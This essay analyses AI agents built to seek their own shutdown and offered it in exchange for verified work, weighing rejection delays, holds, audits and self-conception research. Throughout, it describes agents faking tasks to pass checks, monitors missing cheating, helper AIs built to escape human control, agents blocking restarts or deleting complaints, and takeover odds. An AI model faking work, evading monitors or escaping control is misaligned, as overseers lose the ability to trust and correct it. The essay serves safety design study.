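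Raising the penalty for rejection to 1,000 hours would reduce the number of remaining errors to about 23. Changing the pass mark works better. If the editor sent the manual back for a single error, the agent would correct every error it could find, since leaving even 20 would mean a 63% chance of rejection. But if there were five errors that the agent couldn't find, the editor would reject the manual about one time in five, which would weaken the deterrent against faking.

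A program can also reach a pass mark without doing the task. One check that Zeng and colleagues built for their software projects tests a program that works out web page layouts. A single default value is correct for most elements on a page, so a program that always printed it would seem mostly right. Their check therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

Refuse crews on "task and finish" arrangements offer a human comparison, because they can go home as soon as they complete their round. *Summary of health and safety issues in waste collection services*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the safe management of these arrangements among the issues to consider when designing a service. It also attributes two-thirds of reported deaths to encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, but doesn't give the number that happened on task-and-finish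 rounds. The regulator evidently thinks the arrangement needs managing, which gives some support to the worry about rushing but doesn't show how common rushing is. Unlike the agent, the crew also has to return to the same streets the next week.

### Why shutdown makes late faults worse

A contractor who hands over bad work may have to repair it, lose the last payment or find that nobody will hire them again. The firm can't penalize a shutdown-seeking agent once it has stopped, so the agent has a reason to avoid faults that would appear before shutdown and delay it, but no reason to avoid faults that would appear afterwards.

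Suppose the translation agent would need eight hours to compare the bolt settings in its draft with the German original, and the editor checks only the language. An agent that wanted a good manual would make the comparison, but a shutdown-seeking agent would skip it, even if it thought one setting in fifty was wrong. It could do this without hiding anything or intending any harm.

The firm could threaten to restart the agent if a fault came to light. This would act as a guarantee, because an agent that wanted to stay off would have its shutdown reversed. But it would also give the agent a reason to make a restart impossible. One reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft predicted that an agent might destroy itself so completely that nobody could turn it on again, which would be the mildest way to prevent a restart. The threat also fails if the agent doesn't regard the restarted program as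 itself.

An agent that only wanted to be off for a while might be easier to threaten. But Goldstein and Robinson warn that, before shutting down, it might set up cyber defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it was "asleep", especially if it also had a second goal to return to.

The firm can still learn from a late fault and change the check for the next agent. If it orders fifty manuals a month, all with a fault that takes six months on average to surface, it will hear of the first one after about two weeks, because some faults surface early by chance and this is more likely to happen with many manuals. A firm that orders one manual a year would learn far more slowly. The lesson doesn't affect the agent that made the mistake, so each new agent has the same reason to skip whatever the check doesn't cover.

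### The helper left behind

The most dangerous thing that a shutdown-seeking agent could leave behind is another AI. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft doubted that the agent's helpers would be as safe as Goldstein and Robinson expected. In the reader's scenario, people ask a shutdown-seeking AI to write software for an AI assistant that will do alignment research (work on giving AI systems the goals that people intend), and offer it access to the shutdown button in return.

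The reader pointed out that the AI may find it easier to control the assistant than to give it good goals. The AI could build an assistant that wants to break free and prevent it from doing so. People would test the assistant, find it useful and let the AI shut down. The assistant would then try to escape human control and pursue its real goal.

Goldstein and Robinson defended a similar claim elsewhere in the thread, after the writer known as Gwern objected that suicidal models aren't very helpful if they produce non-suicidal versions of themselves along the way. They replied that an AI creating a successor would worry about the same alignment problems as people do, and would make the successor shutdown-seeking for the same reasons. Gwern asked why it should care. Making an AI want its own shutdown doesn't make it want other AIs to shut down, he argued, and what a different AI does is "not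 in its reward function". He thought it would care only if its builders had somehow taught it which copies, variants and successors count as itself, which he considered a much harder problem.

Gwern is right about what happens after the maker shuts down. While the maker is still running, a rebellious helper could delay the maker's shutdown, which gives the maker a reason to control the helper, but the forum scenario already allows for that. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is a general goal that suits any task, so an agent might give it to its helpers. The agent would do so if that were the quickest way to get a helper that behaves until the check is over. The maker might also fear that a helper that was still free would switch it back on, but only if the maker could think of a reason the helper would need it.

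Selection makes the problem worse, because agents that want to shut down disappear and leave behind any helpers that don't. Gwern noted that models without the wish to shut down would be "highly selected for", even if nobody tried to remove that wish. A builder could forbid the agent to create or launch other programs, but this would rule out alignment research and much other software work.

### Making the check harder to fool

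One way to prevent gaming is to hide the test from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks, though they could still write code just to pass the tests. In the translation job, the agent can know that an editor will read ten pages, as long as it can't find out which ten.

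A second AI can also read the agent's record of its work and look for cheating. Monitors of this kind caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on software projects. If such a monitor were the only check in the earlier model of a 100-hour job with a two-hour fake, the rejection delay would need to be 11 to 15 hours for short problems and about 55 to 150 hours for software projects. Adding another check helps if the two miss different things. Suppose each misses 40% of fakes and rejects 5% of honest work, independently of the other. The delay needed would fall from about 69 hours to 19, because only 16% of fakes would get past both. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent trying to cheat would look for fakes that both checks miss.

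Zeng and colleagues designed their verifiers to guard against adversarial code from the agents. They ran the code separately from the grader, rebuilt each program from its source and hid the expected answers. They then attacked their own verifiers and blocked every trick that worked. One trick made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. Even checks written by careful engineers had serious gaps that were found only when somebody looked for them, and a shutdown-seeking agent would look for them too. Because the benchmark's builders made these attacks themselves, the results don't show how often agents try such tricks.

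Goldstein and Robinson suggest that people could use vetted shutdown-seeking systems to help design barriers for new ones. But using one to check whether a task is finished would be a mistake if it could shut down as soon as it gave a verdict, because it could shut down sooner by giving one without reading the work.

Spot audits work much better when they sample pages within each job than when they sample whole jobs. The editor's ten-page sample misses 20 faked pages about one time in three, but a sample of 20 would miss them about one time in nine and a sample of 30 about one time in thirty. If the firm instead audits one manual in ten from cover to cover and accepts the rest unread, a fake has a 90% chance of passing even if the audits are perfect, and deterring a two-hour fake of a 100-hour job would take a rejection delay of 880 hours. An audit after shutdown doesn't deter faking, but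 the firm can still learn from it that its check is weak.

Dividing the work into stages can expose a fault while the agent is still running. In Zeng and colleagues' chained software projects, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. If early mistakes make later steps fail, an agent that must pass every step to be shut down has a reason to get the early ones right. Some of the gap must come from differences among projects and among models, though, because weak agents fail early and late steps alike. Zeng and colleagues propose separating the two effects by starting each step from a correct solution.

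No later stage tests the work from the final stage, so a builder could add a stage that only uses that work. For example, the translation agent might have to answer technicians' questions from its own English manual before the firm would shut it down. The drawback is that an honest agent also has to pass every stage. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Zeng and colleagues tested, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole projects.

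### Holding back shutdown until faults show

The firm could also keep the agent running for some time after the manual passes, and shut it down only if no fault has appeared. Suppose faults take six months to appear on average, and a fault that has not yet appeared is equally likely to do so at any moment. Then a share 1 − e^(−H/6) of faults will appear within *H* months, which is 39% for three months and 86% for a year.

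A hold can deter faking even if it doesn't reveal most faults. In the worst case, a two-hour fake always passes the immediate check, while honest work takes 100 hours and has no late faults. If a fault surfaces during the hold, the agent must redo the task and the hold restarts. The table shows the average time until shutdown.

| Length of hold | Faults that surface during it | Honest work | Faking |
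|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 830 hours | 797 hours |
| 3 months | 39% | 2,290 hours | 2,845 hours |
| 6 months | 63% | 4,480 hours | 7,532 hours |
| 12 months | 86% | 8,860 hours | 27,999 hours |

Honest work becomes the quicker route to shutdown once the hold lasts about 37 days, even though fewer than one fault in five would appear in that time. An agent whose fake fails late in the hold has wasted the time it spent waiting, so the hold itself acts as a rejection delay.

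Honest agents have to wait too. With a 37-day hold, a 100-hour job takes almost 1,000 hours, and if the honest work contains a fault, the agent has to wait all over again. The firm might not mind, because it can use the manual in the meantime. It could also run the agent on very little computing power, as in a slow shutdown, provided the agent still counted this as running. But a hold, like any long delay, makes the other routes to shutdown more attractive. For an agent that discounts shutdown by 1% for every hour of waiting, the hold would have to last about six months. A shutdown that far away would be worth practically nothing to the agent, so almost any other way out would look better.

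The 37 days also depend on faults being equally likely to surface at any time. If technicians consult the page about the bolt only at the yearly service, a three-month hold will usually miss the mistake. Having a technician work through the manual on a real machine would be better, because it might reveal in a few days the faults that would take a year to surface in ordinary use. The agent also gains if nobody hears about a fault during the hold, so it might quietly correct its mistakes if it could still edit the manual, which would be useful, or delete the technicians' complaints if it had access to their messages.

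A hold wouldn't expose the assistant in the forum scenario, because its maker would keep it in check while the maker was running. The firm would have to separate the two, keep the maker running and watch how the assistant behaved in a closed environment. Even then, an assistant that understood what was happening might behave well until the hold ended. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal doesn't really help with an AI that acts safely under test so that people will release it.

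## Whether the agent has reason to trust the bargain

An agent whose only goal is shutdown will work only if it expects the work to lead to shutdown. It must be able to tell what counts as finishing the task and believe that the firm will then lift the barrier to shutdown. The result must also count as shutdown to the agent, which depends on what the agent, a computer program, takes itself to be.

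### What the agent would count as shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as a drop in the agent's computing use below a threshold. This is easy to measure, but the definition doesn't specify how long usage must stay low or which computers count as the agent's own. An agent that moved its work to a second machine might meet it while carrying on as before.

Goldstein and Robinson also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown, and the difference determines whether the firm can use the same agent twice. An agent that wants to be off at least once is satisfied after the first manual, so the firm has nothing to offer it for a second. An agent that values every shutdown will work for each one, but a reader of the 2023 draft pointed out that it might also try to control both the off-switch and the on-switch so it could turn itself off and on forever. An agent that wants to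 stay off permanently avoids both problems, but any restart breaks the firm's side of the bargain.

### Which "itself" has to stop

Gwern raised a more basic objection in the comments on Goldstein and Robinson's draft. Programs such as AutoGPT pursue a goal by calling a language model over and over, sometimes running many instances at once, and he asked what it would mean for such a system to shut "itself" off. If the agent is a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one fragment of text), it has already stopped before any program uses its output. If it is the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it might have to erase every copy, including copies on servers it can't reach. He also asked whether a model would still be the same agent after being compressed, merged with another model or trained further.

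Goldstein and Robinson replied that some AI agents keep their memories in a running text file, and that shutdown could mean adding nothing more to it. They also expected an AI with human-level general intelligence to have some representation of what counts as itself, and shutdown could be defined relative to that. Gwern answered that an agent could go on acting with its memory file frozen, or keep a second copy elsewhere. He doubted that his questions had factual answers. People could adopt a practical rule that the agent should count anything that would cause harm if left running as part of itself. But an AI that could apply that rule accurately would already have solved harder problems than shutdown, and its builders would have no need to make it seek shutdown.

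Gwern's argument shows that nothing about a model fixes what "itself" means, but its builders may be able to choose a meaning. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to hold different self-conceptions, using 1,200 short dialogues for each self-conception. One version of each model was trained to identify as its weights, for example, and another as one running process. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho told the models that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was them. The untrained models answered yes less than 1% of the time, the weights versions 70% of the time and the process versions never.

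The answers also affected what the models would accept. When a maintainer proposed to shut a model down, delete its weights and give its work to an identical copy, the weights versions approved 74% of the time, but only 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. The process versions approved 11% and 5% of the time. For a model that identifies with its weights, a shutdown that leaves a copy running barely counts as an ending. None of these models wanted to be shut down, but an agent that did and thought this way would conclude that the firm hadn't kept its side of the bargain if a copy was still running.

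The table applies four of Hao and Ho's definitions to the translation job.

| The agent takes itself to be | It ends when | Does stopping the translation process pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| One running process | That process ends | Yes |
| Its weights | No copy of them exists anywhere | Not while the firm keeps the file |
| Its model family | No version of the model remains | Not while the developer keeps any version |
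| Its goal | No system pursues that goal | Not while any other shutdown-seeking agent runs |

The last row is awkward for Goldstein and Robinson, who say one strength of shutdown as a goal is that agents doing different jobs could all share it.

A builder would want the first row. Even there, under Hao and Ho's definition, replacing the content of the process's context (the text it is working from) would produce a different individual. An agent that took this to be its own end might wipe its record and never deliver the manual. Goldstein and Robinson have a similar worry about an agent that believes it ceases to exist whenever it changes.

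The evidence that builders can choose an agent's self-conception is preliminary. Hao and Ho measured choices in hypothetical scenarios, trained each version of the model only once, and didn't test whether the self-conception survives further training.

### Restarts and parallel copies

Restarts can make an honest agent run longer than one that fakes its work. Suppose the agent counts a restarted program as itself and wants to minimize its total running time over all jobs. With a ten-hour rejection delay, a single translation takes about 106 hours on average if the agent is honest and 230 if it fakes. But firms reuse good translators. If the firm restarts an honest agent for another manual 90% of the time, the agent can expect to run for about 1,060 hours in all, while an agent that is caught faking and never used again runs for only 230. Honest work remains the quicker way to stay off only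 if the firm reuses good agents less than 54% of the time.

An agent that identifies with its process has no such worry, since the restarted program is somebody else.

A pause is ambiguous in a different way, because it may or may not count as shutdown. If falling below a computing threshold is enough, every maintenance pause gives the agent the promised shutdown, even if it hasn't finished the task. If only permanent shutdown counts, whether a pause fulfils the promise depends on what the firm does afterwards, which the agent can't know when it stops.

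Suppose the firm runs a thousand copies, each translating a different manual, and stops each copy when its manual passes. If each copy identifies with its own process, nothing changes. If each identifies with the weights, the copy that finishes first gains nothing, because 999 others are still running. Goldstein and Robinson report a reviewer's warning that identifying with the weights is particularly dangerous, since the agent might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of itself was off. Philosophers haven't settled what the builder should count as the agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, describes one view on which each instance's persona is a candidate mind, and another that groups the same persona across instances.

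Copies that all want to be shut down can also spread the risk of faking. Suppose fifty of them work on one manual, and the firm stops them all as soon as any submission passes. If each submits a two-hour fake and each fake independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The firm could prevent this by accepting only one submission from the group.

Copies with separate interests might still cooperate. Conitzer points out that under some theories of rational choice, an AI should help similar AIs get shut down, because its own helpfulness is evidence that they will help it. He thinks adding "without outside help from other AIs" to the shutdown goal might be enough to prevent this. Any firm that used one copy to check another's work would need a precaution like this.

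### Whether the firm will keep its word

An agent can't rely on a promise whose terms it doesn't understand. With the ten-hour delay, honest translation is quicker than faking only if the agent thinks a good manual has at least a 46% chance of passing. A vague standard such as "reasonable" could lower its estimate below that. The firm can publish the standard, but a dishonest agent could then see what to imitate.

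Even if the standard is clear, the firm has a motive to break its promise, because it would most like to keep an agent that has just delivered an excellent manual. Conitzer raises a related worry that people relied on to switch off a dangerous AI may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. He also fears that operators whose system shuts itself down would keep restarting it in stronger sandboxes until it worked for them despite having dangerous capabilities.

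The less the agent trusts the firm, the more attractive it finds routes to shutdown that don't depend on the firm's word. Suppose it could provoke its operators into shutting it down in 150 hours on average. If it thinks the firm will shut it down after an accepted manual with probability *c*, and will otherwise hand it another manual, honest work takes an average of 106/*c* hours. The agent will work honestly only if *c* is above roughly 70%. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that an AI unsure whether people will follow through needs more generous terms to compensate for the risk. In a conditional shutdown, the firm can't offer more shutdown, so it has to ask for less work. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the firm will keep its word, the job has to take less than 75 hours.

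A mechanism removes some of the firm's temptation to break the bargain. If a control program gives the agent access to the button as soon as the check passes, nobody at the firm has a chance to reconsider. But the firm wrote the program, can change it, and controls everything the agent sees of it, so the agent still has to trust the firm, though only once, before it starts work. A mechanism also rewards a fake that passes the check, whereas a person could notice something wrong and refuse. But a person who can refuse a suspicious manual can also refuse a good one, so the firm may lose in trust what it gains in protection against fakes. A mechanism is therefore the better choice when the check is good, and a promise is more defensible when the check is poor.

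Courts might also enforce the bargain. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* considers giving AIs the legal right to sue, but warns that AIs might not trust human courts to rule against humans when it mattered. A shutdown-seeking agent would also have to keep running to sue.

### Showing that earlier agents were paid

An AI has good reason to be suspicious of any offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control an AI's memories and inputs, and routinely test AIs in made-up situations. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a company's policy of being honest with its AIs works only if the AIs believe the company has adopted it.

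Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving AIs whatever they want that costs little, as long as they aren't caught undermining human control. If the AI gets 99% of what it could hope for by cooperating, it shouldn't try to seize control unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will follow through. At 50% confidence, a takeover with even odds is worth trying. The post argues that developers should keep their side of a deal where the AI can see it, even in experiments. In a small trial it describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a charitable donation for answering a history question, and the donation was then made.

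A firm that offers shutdown should find it easy to follow through, because it will usually stop a trial run anyway. Showing that it followed through is harder. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it exists, so if shutdown means ceasing to exist, it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down. They see this as an advantage, since the agent has less reason to worry about having failed. But by the same argument, the agent can never observe that the firm has kept its promise. If the firm restarts it with a record of its earlier shutdown, the agent learns that the firm restarts agents. Its evidence has to come from the histories of other agents, which the firm itself compiled, so an outside auditor would probably be more useful to this agent than to one that wanted money.

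*Being honest with AIs* suggests that a company could avoid deceiving AIs about deals, reserve a particular phrase for when it is being honest, or compensate AIs later for harm they suffered by helping. The phrase would let the company run fake trials without making its real offers less credible, but an agent that knew the phrase might behave differently in the trials. Compensation fits this design badly because it relies on the company saving the model's weights so that people can repay it later, and an agent that identifies with its weights wants them deleted.

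### The argument for refusing to work

A commenter under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* argued that a clever enough agent would refuse the bargain even if it trusted the firm completely. The argument treats "work or keep running" as a threat, and it depends on four premises:

1. The builders will create the agent only if they expect it to do the task.
2. They can predict this well enough that they would probably never create an agent disposed to refuse.
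3. The agent would rather never have existed than exist, work and be shut down.
4. The agent chooses as though its decision also settled what the builders predicted about it.

Giving in therefore makes the agent's creation more likely, which it doesn't want, so it refuses. The fourth premise comes from logical decision theory, under which an agent considers the effects of being the kind of agent that makes a given choice. Under the more familiar causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. Since it already exists and refusing can't undo that, it does the task.

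The third premise doesn't follow from wanting shutdown, because only something that has existed can be shut down. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it shuts down and nothing otherwise. Never existing is worth 0 to it, so it prefers to be created, work and collect the reward. If it instead loses 1 for every hour it runs, the translation job gives it a total of −106, which is worse than never existing, and the premise holds. With a discount, the two rules rank all of a running agent's plans identically, but only the first makes existing better than never existing. A builder worried about refusal should therefore reward the shutdown and not penalize the running. The computing-power definition needs similar care, because an agent that doesn't exist uses no computing power and so is always below the threshold.

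Even with an hourly penalty, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents creation often enough. Suppose the builders always create agents that would comply, and keep any agent that refuses running for 1,000 hours before giving up. Complying takes 106 hours, so refusing is better only if the builders create refusers less than about 11% of the time. But if the builders give up after 50 hours, refusing is better under either decision theory because it is quicker.

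Zhang first replied that if the AI was doing decision theory at all, the builders had already failed and would want it to shut down rather than finish the task. The commenter answered that working in order to be shut down is already decision theory. The commenter is right, but working toward shutdown takes only ordinary reasoning about means and ends. The commenter's further claim that a slightly smarter AI would reject the bargain is a guess.

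Zhang also suggested that the agent might value having been created, even while wanting to shut down, which would defeat the third premise. With the hourly penalty, creation would have to be worth more than 106 to the agent. His other reply was that if an agent refuses and shuts itself down, the tripwire has served its purpose, and "we live to fight another day". That is a reasonable defence of a tripwire, but a firm that wanted a manual still wouldn't have it. Zhang acknowledged that the tripwire would fail if an agent instead decided to kill people for the same decision-theoretic reasons, though he wasn't convinced that this was likely.

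The commenter objected that each reply required the builders to control the agent's goals more precisely, to the point of making it glad to exist. This supports the earlier point that builders with that much control wouldn't need a bargain. That point seems a stronger objection than the refusal argument because it doesn't depend on any theory of choice.

### Creating a mind that wants to stop

Another commenter thought there should be a strong bias against the strategy on moral grounds. The commenter wrote that creating a mind that wishes not to exist might be fine, but might also be like creating someone in constant extreme suffering. Conditional shutdown goes further, because the builders deliberately leave the wish unsatisfied until the agent has worked for them. Rejection delays and holds work only because the agent wants to leave the state they keep it in, and the firms that are worst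 at checking the work need the longest delays.

The bargain can work whether or not the agent has feelings. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs need only act as though they can make deals. She sees a further reason to make deals if AIs were moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, because people would then care about AIs getting some of what they want. But if an agent wants to be shut down, the same concern is a reason to shut it down immediately, without asking for a manual first.

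Zhang partly shared the intuition that the agent might suffer, but thought it came mostly from the comparison with suicidal people. He expected an unmet wish for shutdown to be much like any other unmet goal, though he wasn't certain. The comparison may well mislead, because people who want to die are often trying to escape pain or hopelessness, and builders can instil the wish directly without giving the agent anything to escape from. How they instil it could still matter. An hourly penalty makes running itself the thing the agent avoids, which is uncomfortably close to the Meeseeks, while a reward for shutting down only gives it something to seek. People might not be able to detect any moral difference between the two from the agent's behaviour, since with a discount both lead a running agent to make the same choices.

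## How much useful work such agents could deliver

A shutdown-seeking agent that trusts the firm can deliver useful work only if it is able to do the task and unable to get past the barrier. An agent with too little ability writes a bad manual, and one with too much opens the safe instead of writing the manual. How much useful work the design could deliver depends on how wide this usable range of ability is for the jobs people care about, and on how much of its time the agent spends on the job.

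### The usable range

Goldstein and Robinson say that a weak agent may not be able to work out which skills would get it past the barrier to shutdown, or how to acquire them, while a highly capable agent may shut itself down at once. They think the second outcome would mean that the builders weren't yet good enough at designing barriers, and should be relieved that the agent wanted only to shut down.

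Conitzer treats an AI's ability as a list of scores, one for each skill, and gives an informal proof that a shutdown goal would keep builders from ever creating a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that for every dangerous set of scores, some lower set is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that the builders test an AI with scores between those two sets before building a stronger one, that this AI goes straight to the shutdown button, and that the builders then stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses them mainly to show where the idea could fail. Even if they hold, all the useful work has to come from AIs that can't yet escape. Conitzer accepts that people might lose an unrestrained AI that would have turned out well.

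Scoring each skill separately shows where the range is wide. The translation agent could be excellent at technical German but very bad at cracking codes, so a safe with a cryptographic lock would leave plenty of room for useful work. The range is narrower for a programming agent, because the skill that finds faults in a customer's software also finds faults in the barrier. Zhang listed this difficulty first among potential issues, warning that there may be no suitable tripwire problem, because any problem is either so easy that every useful AI can solve it or so hard that an AI able to solve it is already out of control. He advised erring on the easy side, which is sensible for a tripwire but reduces the amount of work people get.

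A commenter under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* thought the idea would work only on a machine too dumb to be useful, which people could switch off themselves. That seems too strong for translation, but it may be about right for AI research. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft argued that human-level generality probably requires some self-improvement, and that any system able to alter its own workings can also shut itself down, which would make it useless. The reader suggested a possible exception, a machine that builds one very competent successor and then stops, but such a machine has little reason to be careful about its successor's goals.

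### Time spent looking for a way out

An agent inside the usable range doesn't know that it is, so it may waste effort looking for a way out. Conitzer can imagine this happening if somebody applied the idea straightforwardly to one of today's language models. He expects future systems to give up the search quickly, because companies that sell AI agents, some of which will handle their customers' purchases, have a strong incentive to make them decide well. He still worries that a company might leave out the shutdown goal just to save the small amount of time its AI would spend searching.

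However, an agent that decides well doesn't always give up quickly. This reference's own illustration makes the condition exact. Suppose the translation agent has *R* hours of honest work left, and each hour of searching has a probability *h* of finding an exit. If the agent goes back to work now, it is R hours from shutdown. If it searches for one more hour first, its expected time is

1 + (1 − h)R

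This is shorter than R when

h × R > 1

For an agent with 100 hours of work left, another hour of searching for a way to fake completion is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1%. With 1,000 hours left, the threshold is 0.1%, so long tasks encourage more searching. If the chance were always 2% an hour, an agent with a 100-hour job would never start work, because searching would take another 50 hours on average, however long it had already searched.

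In practice, an hour of failed searching should make the agent less confident that an exit exists. The table shows how long it would search before turning to the job if it initially thought there was a 50% chance of one.

| Average time to find the exit, if there is one | Search before a 100-hour job | Search before a 1,000-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.6 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 10 hours | 22 hours | 46 hours |
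| 100 hours | none | 220 hours |

These numbers support Conitzer's advice that exits should be puzzles the agent solves at once or never. They give less support to his argument from good decision-making, because the agent that searches for 220 hours is deciding correctly by its own standards. It would start work sooner only if the exits, or its beliefs about them, changed.

The agent could also spend time acquiring skills that would let it reach shutdown without doing the task. Goldstein and Robinson doubted that shutdown-seeking AIs would be keener than others to develop dangerous capabilities, because such capabilities help with most goals. They also thought these agents might be safer in any case, because they would use the capabilities only to shut down. They may be right about the danger, but an agent would still do less useful work if it spent a week learning to crack codes instead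 of translating.

### Splitting a long job

The firm could divide a 1,000-hour translation among fresh instances of the agent and shut each one down when its part passes. This can reduce the total time spent searching for an exit, but only if the parts are short enough. If an exit takes ten hours on average to find, ten instances with 100 hours of work each would search for up to 22 hours apiece, or 220 hours in all, compared with 46 hours for a single agent. An instance would have no reason to search if its part took 20 hours or less.

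Each instance must first read the glossary and the earlier chapters. If that takes two hours, a 20-hour part leaves 18 hours for translation. The job then needs 56 instances, which spend a total of 112 hours reading. This 11% overhead is small compared with the alternatives. Short parts also deter faking. If a fake takes two hours to make and passes 5% of the time, getting one accepted takes 40 hours on average, while honest work on a 20-hour part takes about 21, so the firm doesn't need a rejection delay.

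Splitting the work has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. An instance that is about to stop gains nothing by leaving clear notes for the next one, so the firm has to check the notes as well as the translation. It also has to check 56 pieces and look for inconsistencies between them, such as a bolt that has one name in chapter 3 and another in chapter 9. Some work can't be split up this way, like a proof that depends on one idea that takes months to find. Splitting also requires each instance to regard only its own process as itself, not the other 55.

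Longer jobs also give an agent more reason to provoke its operators. If frightening them gets it shut down in 150 hours, it will do a 100-hour job honestly but frighten them instead of doing a 1,000-hour one. This fits the forum reader's expectation that provocation would be a problem mainly for large tasks, such as automating alignment research.

### When the agents stop

Conitzer describes a case in which the shutdown itself causes the harm. A very powerful AI stays in the inner sandbox for a long time and helps with many things, and people come to depend on it, possibly for their survival. Then it works out how to reach the button that shuts it down. He thinks this is more likely if escaping the sandbox inherently takes a long time.

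People might be able to go back to a slightly weaker AI that hadn't found a way to shut down without finishing its task, provided the shutdown didn't do too much damage first. But if the AI found a way because something in the world had changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, older AIs may be able to use it too. If somebody published a flaw in the control program that the translation firm uses, all its agents might stop within an hour, and each replacement might read about the flaw and stop as well. Ordinary software also fails on many machines at once, but these agents would be looking for a way to shut down.

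Shutting each agent down after its job doesn't remove the problem, because the firm still depends on a supply of new agents that will work. So Goldstein and Robinson's claim that a shutdown-seeking agent fails safely is true of the agent's actions, but losing its work may still harm people. A late manual is only a nuisance, but a hospital that had handed over its drug orders would have to pay constantly to keep people or other software ready to take over.

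Permanent services, such as watching a computer network for faults, are also a poor fit because the job never ends. R therefore has no limit, and even a tiny chance of finding an exit justifies searching. The firm would have to create an end, for example by running each agent for an eight-hour shift. It would also need to check whether the agent had watched properly, since the shift ends either way.

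### A payment that comes once

An employer can pay people every month, pay more for better work and keep good people for years. A firm can reward an agent with shutdown only once, can't offer a larger reward for an excellent manual, and loses the agent when it gives the reward. The firm can start another copy, so it loses less than an employer whose best translator leaves, but it loses whatever the agent learned about the firm's machines and vocabulary.

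Redwood Research's 2026 post on satisfying cheap preferences explains that developers can't honestly test different offers on an AI that wants its weights stored permanently, because in the end they either store the weights or don't. Shutdown has the same problem for an agent that identifies with its weights. If the agent identifies with a single process, developers can run as many honest trials as they like and shut down every instance that has earned it.

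The firm can vary the timing of shutdown, provided the agent is impatient for it. In the earlier example, the agent left in about 45 of the draft's 100 errors when it only had to meet a pass mark. The firm could instead accept every such manual but delay shutdown by a fixed time for each error the editor finds. An hour of correction removes four errors from the manual and, on average, 0.2 from the editor's ten-page sample, so correcting brings shutdown sooner if each error found delays it by more than five hours. At six hours per error, the agent will correct every error it can find.

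This rewards quality in finer steps than a pass mark does, but the most the firm can offer is shutdown on delivery. It also rewards only what the editor counts, so if two translations have the same number of errors, the agent is shut down no sooner for the one that is much easier to follow.

### Whether shutdown is easier to instil than the task

Opinions differ widely on how useful such agents would be. Slime Mold Time Mold expects the machine to cooperate and find very creative solutions, as long as people promise to switch it off afterwards. Thornley, whose definition of the shutdown problem also requires agents to pursue goals competently, thinks agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to be of much use. He says this in passing and refers readers to Martin and colleagues and to Goldstein and Robinson for another view.

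He is plainly right about an agent that can reach its own shutdown button. A barrier gives the agent a reason to work, but only on whatever will get it past the barrier. Thornley would instead train an agent to have no preference between runs of different lengths, but to prefer some outcomes to others among runs of the same length. Such an agent could want a good manual for its own sake, so it would have a reason to be careful about things no editor checks.

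In the *Mr. Meeseeks* thread, Zhang gave a fuller answer to the commenter who had said that builders could instil the task instead. He argued that builders might learn to make an AI pursue the goal they gave it before they learned to stop it from killing people along the way, and that immediate shutdown leaves little room for such harm. He added that builders already risk producing a wish for shutdown by accident, since an agent that wants shutdown too much is half of the standard shutdown problem. The commenter accepted that a suicidal AI might work as a fire alarm, warning people that systems above a certain level were too capable, but was "confident it doesn't work" when the AI has to work for its shutdown.

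Gwern doubted that training could make a general model want to be shut down. In his comments on Goldstein and Robinson's draft, he argued that a model rewarded for pressing a shutdown button in one simple environment would learn to press it only there. It could tell almost at once when it was in a different environment, where it would have no reason to look for a button. The reply was that language agents, programs built around a language model, take their goal in plain English, so somebody could write that the agent's goal is to be shut down.

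A designer could just as easily make an accurate translation the agent's goal as make it the condition for shutdown. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, but most paid work is much closer to translation than to human flourishing. Offering shutdown in exchange for work has a real advantage only where wanting the result for its own sake would be dangerous and the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. An agent that wanted the proof above everything might seize other people's computers to look for it. A shutdown-seeking agent able to do that could probably also get past the barrier to its shutdown, and would shut itself down instead.

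### The safety tax

Goldstein and Robinson use the term *safety tax* for the usefulness that people give up in exchange for the safety of a design like theirs. Having no AI would be the safest option, but it would give up all of AI's usefulness. If the tax is high, some firms will have an incentive to build AIs without the protection, and even a few firms doing so could create serious risks.

The searching model gives a rough estimate of one part of the tax. In the example of the 100-hour job and the exit that takes ten hours to find, each manual takes 122 hours of running time if there is in fact no exit, because every agent searches for 22 hours before translating. If there is an exit, eight agents in nine find it and leave without translating anything, so the firm needs about 180 hours of running time per manual. This is less than one might expect because the agents that leave do so early.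 On a 1,000-hour job with such an exit, 98 agents in 99 leave, and each manual takes about 1,980 hours. Checks, delays and holds add to these totals, and a competitor without a barrier needs none of this extra time.

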